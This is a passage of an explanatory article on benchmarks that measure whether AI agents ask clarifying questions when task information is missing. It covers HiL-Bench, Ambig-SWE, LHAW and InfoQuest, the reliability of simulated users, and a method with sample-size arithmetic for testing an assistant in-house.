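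Few tests do all of this. In QuestBench, for example, nobody can deduce a puzzle's answer without the missing fact, but the model only picks a question from a list.

### HiL-Bench

Elfeki and colleagues designed HiL-Bench (April 2026) to meet most of these conditions. Half of its 300 tasks are database queries and half are software repairs. Annotators took the tasks from two existing benchmarks, choosing ones that leading models could nearly always solve. They then hid three to five facts in each task, for a total of 1,131.

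Each hidden fact had to have one exact answer that appeared nowhere in the files, was not revealed by another hidden fact, and was hard to guess. Annotators could hide a precise timeout in milliseconds, but not a common default such as three retries, which an experienced developer would try anyway.

The researchers then checked that the information missing from each task was both necessary and sufficient to complete it. The reference models had to fail at least 95% of the time when they could not ask questions, and at least one had to succeed close to 90% of the time when it had every missing fact.

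The first check tests each task as a whole rather than each missing fact. If a task lacks four facts and one is impossible to guess, models will fail even if the other three are easy to guess. Human reviewers therefore judged whether each fact was necessary, examining every task in five or six rounds.

In the main test, agents could question a simulated colleague but had to decide for themselves when to ask. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded.

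| Model | Database queries, all facts supplied | Database queries, agent had to ask | Software repairs, all facts supplied | Software repairs, agent had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 87% | 5% | 72% | 3% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 86% | 17% | 64% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 34% | 88% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 38% | 69% | 12% |

GPT-5.3 Codex asked an average of one question per database query, which is far too few when every task lacks at least three facts. Claude asked 4.5 and learned 62% of the facts, but an agent has to learn all of them to finish a task. If Claude had a 62% chance of learning each of four facts, it would learn all four in about 15% of attempts (0.62⁴), and at least once in three attempts 38% of the time, which matches its actual score. The same calculation gives Gemini's actual score of 34%, but it gives almost no successes for the GPT models, which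 is lower than their actual scores. So a moderate improvement in asking can produce a large increase in completed tasks.

Agents also had to start work before they could notice most of the gaps. When Claude could read the request and ask questions but could not open the database, the share of hidden facts it asked about fell from 63% to 11%. It did relatively well on contradictions, which are often visible in the request itself. A test that shows a model only the opening request would therefore measure very little of what an agent needs to do.

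Elfeki and colleagues had a language model classify more than 3,600 failures, and they conclude that each family of models fails in its own way. The GPT models act confidently on false beliefs, while Claude often recognises that it is stuck and submits an answer anyway. The claim about Claude is based on only 9 of 20 runs (45%) in one category of failures on database queries.

### Scoring the questions

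HiL-Bench scores an agent's questions separately from its finished work. *Precision* is the share of its questions that were relevant, and *recall* is the share of the gaps that it resolved. The Ask-F1 score is their harmonic mean:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose that a task has five gaps and an agent asks 50 questions, four of which each resolve a gap. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 8%, so its score is

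2 × 0.08 × 0.80 / (0.08 + 0.80) = 14.5%

An ordinary average would give this agent 44%, although most operators would find the agent very frustrating to use. The harmonic mean is much closer to the lower of the two numbers, so an agent can't make up for poor questions by asking more of them.

But the score can also treat very different agents as equals. Here are two invented agents on a task with four gaps:

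| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | 2 | 8 |
| Relevant questions | 2 | 4 |
| Gaps resolved | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Precision | 100% | 50% |
| Recall | 50% | 100% |
| Ask-F1 | 67% | 67% |
| Can finish the task | No | Yes |

Which agent is better depends on how much time each question takes. If a question takes 5 minutes and a failed task wastes 60, as in the earlier sales example, Agent A loses 10 + 60 = 70 minutes and Agent B loses 40. If a question takes 15 minutes instead, Agent A loses 90 minutes and Agent B loses 120.

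Ask-F1 also gives every gap the same weight, which is reasonable in HiL-Bench because missing any one of them ruins the task. In ordinary work, though, an assistant would get as much credit for asking about the colour of a chart as for asking when the financial year starts. Weighting gaps by their regret, as Ask2Decide measures it, would fix this for tasks that optimisation software can solve. Ask-F1 also ignores when an agent asks, so an agent gets full credit even if it has already built half of a report on a guess.

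The simulated colleague causes other distortions. It fills in at most one gap per question, so an agent that sensibly asks in one message which sales table to use and whether to subtract refunds will get only one answer. When the researchers checked it against human judgements, it also wrongly rejected about 9% of relevant questions. At that rate, an agent that asks one good question about each of four gaps would get all four answers only 0.91⁴ ≈ 69% of the time. The real effect is probably smaller, because the agent can rephrase a rejected question and the researchers added more accepted wordings to the worst tasks.

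A bigger weakness is that every HiL-Bench task has gaps, so the benchmark never tests whether an agent refrains from asking when nothing is missing. Recall would be undefined on such a task because there would be no gaps to find. Irrelevant questions do lower precision, but an agent that had learned to expect several gaps in every request could still score well here and then annoy people at work with needless questions.

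### Results for newer models

The models in the paper are now old. On 5 December 2026, the public leaderboard for Elfeki and colleagues' test showed much higher scores, apparently for the share of all 300 tasks that an agent solved in at least one of three attempts:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 79.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 77.3% |
| Grok 4.7 | 76.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.0% |
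| Gemini 4 Carbon | 50.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 4.3% |

The best models now complete about twice as many tasks as Claude Opus 4.6. By the earlier calculation, an agent could raise its completion rate from 38% to 79% by learning 80% of the facts instead of 62%, so the models' questions may have improved less than their completion rates suggest. Developers may also have trained on the 200 public tasks, or on similar ones.

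The leaderboard scores are not directly comparable with the ones in the paper. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 25% across the two kinds of task in the paper but scores 38% on the leaderboard, while GPT-5.3 Codex scores about 4% in both. Some settings have presumably changed.

A score of 80% over three attempts can also overstate how often the agent would succeed for an operator with a report due, who usually gets one attempt. If the agent solved that 80% of tasks on every attempt, its success rate on a single attempt would be 80%, but if it solved each of them only once, the rate would be about 27%.

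The software around the model also makes a large difference. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) tested HiL-Bench tasks in commercial coding products with their normal settings. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 completed 3% of the tasks, and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 completed 7%. The same models scored 42% and 40% on the leaderboard, where agents run in a research harness called SWE-agent and are told that a knowledgeable person is available. The two sets of runs may have covered different tasks, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap. Some products discourage or prevent questions once the agent has started to write code.

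Trinh and colleagues then gave the agents detailed instructions about asking questions and an extra tool for doing so. Codex rose to 53%, but Claude Code rose only to 15%. Codex responded best to an order that it "MUST ask", which raised its average from about 0.5 questions to 4.7. Claude Code improved when the instructions forbade it to infer answers from the existing code.

That second instruction would be bad for most real work, because an agent would ask for things it could look up. It helps on HiL-Bench because the files never contain the hidden facts. A developer who tuned an assistant on this test alone could easily make it more annoying to use.

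### Other test designs

Three other tests make different compromises:

| | HiL-Bench | *Ambig-SWE* | LHAW | InfoQuest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 300 tasks | 500 bug reports, each in two versions | 285 variants of office, tool-use and software tasks | 1,000 conversations |
| How information goes missing | Annotators hide three to five facts | GPT-4o shortens the report | A program deletes one or two details | A vague message omits the user's situation |
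| Evidence that it matters | Runs with and without the facts, and human review | Lower success with shortened reports | Repeated runs of each variant | None from finished work |
| Cases that need no question | None | The complete reports | Variants where agents can infer the detail | None |
| How asking counts against the agent | Lower precision | Rate of needless questions | Gain per question | Number of turns |
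| Who answers | A program with fixed answers | GPT-4o with the complete report | A model that knows the deleted details | A model that reveals one fact at a time |

*Ambig-SWE* has the best control for needless questions. Its researchers gave each agent either a complete or a shortened bug report at random and recorded whether it asked anything in the first three turns. These are the results for three models when the instructions strongly encouraged questions:

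| Model | Asked about complete reports | Did not ask about shortened reports | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3% | 18% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93% | 6% | 52% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 100% | 50% |

Llama and Qwen had almost the same accuracy, although Llama asked nearly every time and Qwen never did. A tester should therefore report both how often a model asks unnecessarily and how often it fails to ask when it needs to. Encouraging models to ask had unpredictable effects. DeepSeek-v2 missed 31% of the shortened reports with neutral instructions and 94% with the strongest encouragement.

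Detecting a gap was probably easier in this test than in real work, because the shortened reports contained fewer error messages and less code than the vague reports people write. Some models may also have known the answers already. Elfeki and colleagues avoided the benchmark behind *Ambig-SWE* because leading models had memorised many of its problems.

In LHAW, Pu and colleagues removed details from tasks and classified each resulting variant by how agents performed on it. They called a variant *outcome-critical* if every attempt failed, *divergent* if at least one attempt succeeded but the results varied, and *benign* if every attempt reached the same successful result. They discarded variants in which deleting a detail just created a different valid task, as when "users between 18 and 34" becomes "users". The final collection has 121 outcome-critical, 94 divergent and 70 benign variants.

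This is a good way to find out which gaps matter without a human having to judge each one. But the labels depend on luck when there are few attempts. If an agent guesses a detail correctly 30% of the time, three attempts will all fail 34% of the time, making the detail look essential.

Pu and colleagues also measured how much each question helped. On a set of tool-use tasks, being able to ask raised the success rates of both GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 32 percentage points, but GPT-5.2 asked more than twice as many questions.

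They then added a short note to Sonnet's instructions about how busy the user was and when to ask. In 300 runs, Sonnet asked 266 questions when the user was waiting to help and 124 when the user was a busy executive. The gain in partial progress fell from 25.6 to 16.7 points, so Sonnet kept about two thirds of the benefit with fewer than half the questions. The questions it skipped were evidently less useful, on average, than the ones it still asked.

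de Oliveira, Martins and colleagues (2025), in *InfoQuest*, tested ordinary conversation instead of agents. They wrote vague opening messages that could come from either of two people with different goals, and tested each message with both. An assistant that guesses who is writing can't be right for both of them, which is a neat way to stop guessing from paying off. A second model then checked whether the assistant had addressed five points about the person's situation within ten turns. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, with an average of 4.39 points in 8.0 turns. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the worst of the commercial models, with 3.63 points in 9.2 turns.

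The number of turns is hard to interpret because the simulated user revealed at most one fact per message, while a real person might explain three things in one reply. The score also counts only what the assistant found out, so an assistant could get full marks and still give bad advice.

### How realistic the simulated user is

All four tests use a program to answer the model's questions. Two studies from 2026 compared such programs with people on τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents in which a simulated customer might want to return an order.

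Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks. The agent, based on GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most general-purpose models in the customer's role, succeeding up to 77.8% of the time.

The simulated customers made the agent's job easier because they tended to give names and order numbers at the start, while a person might just write "Hi, I need help with a return". Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. An agent that gets the order number unprompted doesn't need to ask for it, so testing with simulated users can hide an agent's failure to ask for information it needs.

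More capable models were not consistently better at imitating people. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini how people differed from models imitating them, some of its habits became more human, but its overall score for similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

People also disagreed with the automatic marking. They judged that 70.6% of the conversations it marked as failures were successes, and that 33% of those it marked as passes were failures or only partial successes. A tester therefore has to check the answer key as well as the simulated user.

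*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept the agent the same and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%, a larger difference than many of the gaps between neighbouring models on a leaderboard.

They also compared simulated customers with people on 18 tasks of varying difficulty. On the tasks where the agent had failed in all five simulated runs, it succeeded with American participants 30.8% of the time. Part of this difference is probably regression to the mean, because the agent will fail some tasks five times in a row by bad luck. On the tasks where it had succeeded in three of five simulated runs, it succeeded with people only 39% of the time, and luck is a weaker explanation for that difference.

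The results also varied by dialect. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of attempts by speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of attempts by speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulated results were also less accurate for the second group, with an average error of 20.3 percentage points compared with 11.7 for the first. An organisation whose staff write differently from the simulated user could therefore get a misleading result, even if the simulation is accurate for other people.

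In both studies, people played customers by following written instructions. A real customer with a parcel to return might explain the problem better or lose patience sooner. The results also concern customer service, and a colleague answering questions about a database may behave differently.

Simulated users can also make a test too hard. HiL-Bench's simulated colleague replies "irrelevant question" to a broad question that a real colleague might answer helpfully. But when it accepts a question, it always gives an exact and correct answer, whereas people in the Ask2Decide sessions often left out the fact that mattered.

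To make simulated users more varied, *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (2026) describes several types of user drawn from records of real interactions. Two annotators who didn't know which type the simulated user was playing identified it correctly 95.8% of the time. This shows that the types differ, but it doesn't show that any of them behaves like a real person.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tried a more direct check in a small pilot. Nine annotators read logged conversations in the role of the user and judged whether they would have ended the conversation where the simulated user did. This check needs few resources, but it can't show what people would have left out, because the annotators can't change what the user has already written.

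Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users to compare agents on a broad set of tasks, then repeating a smaller selection of easy and hard tasks with people to see whether the ranking holds. This seems sensible, since testing every task with people would be expensive and relying only on simulated users would be risky.

### Testing your own assistant

A finance team could test its assistant along these lines:

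1. Collect finished tasks whose results somebody has checked. Have the person who set each task write down everything the assistant needed to know.
2. Make a second version of each task by removing a fact. Delete it in some tasks and replace it with a vague phrase in others.
3. Run the shortened versions several times with questions switched off. If the assistant reliably succeeds anyway, count the task as one that needs no question. Run the complete versions too, and drop any task that the assistant can't do with full information.
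4. Give the missing facts to a simulated user. Have it answer fully in some runs and briefly in others, and sometimes reply that it doesn't know.
5. Run both versions in random order, with the software and instructions that staff actually use. Count any explicit request to the operator for information or permission as a question, as Huang and colleagues do in AM-BENCH, but not doubts that appear only in the model's reasoning.
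6. Record how often the assistant finishes the task, which gaps it resolves and how many questions it asks. Report needless questions on complete tasks separately.
7. Repeat about 20 tasks with real operators and see whether the better assistant still comes out ahead.

To combine the results, the team can estimate the minutes lost per task:

minutes lost = questions × minutes per question + failure rate × minutes per failure

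Suppose a new version of the assistant asks two more questions per task and fails 20 percentage points less often. If each question takes 5 minutes and each failure takes 60, the extra questions add 10 minutes per task and the reduction in failures saves an average of 12, so the new version is only slightly better.

The number of tasks needed depends on how small a difference the team wants to detect. It should run both versions of the assistant on the same tasks, so that differences in difficulty affect both equally. Let *d* be the difference in their completion rates and *s* the share of tasks that one version completes and the other doesn't. The number of tasks needed is about

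*n* = 7.84 × *s* / *d*²

The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. The table assumes *s* is 30%. For comparison, the last column gives the number of tasks for each version if the two versions do different tasks and the old one completes half of its tasks.

| Difference in completion rate | Tasks needed, same tasks for both | Tasks needed for each version, different tasks |
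|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 940 | 1,560 |
| 10 points | 235 | 385 |
| 15 points | 105 | 165 |
| 20 points | 60 | 90 |

A team with 60 tasks can therefore detect a large improvement in a new version, but not a small one. Running the same 60 tasks ten times each would reduce the effect of luck within each task but would not show how the assistant handles other kinds of gap. The 20 tasks with real operators can reveal only a very large difference.

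The same arithmetic applies to public leaderboards. With 300 separate tasks for each model and scores near 80%, a test can reliably detect only differences of about 10 points or more. The top three models on the HiL-Bench leaderboard are within 4 points of one another, so their order means little without a task-by-task comparison.

The complete tasks need a separate calculation because the team hopes to see no questions on them. If an assistant asks nothing on *n* complete tasks, the 95% upper confidence bound on its rate of needless questions is about 3/*n*. After 30 complete tasks without a question, it could still be asking needlessly on one in ten.
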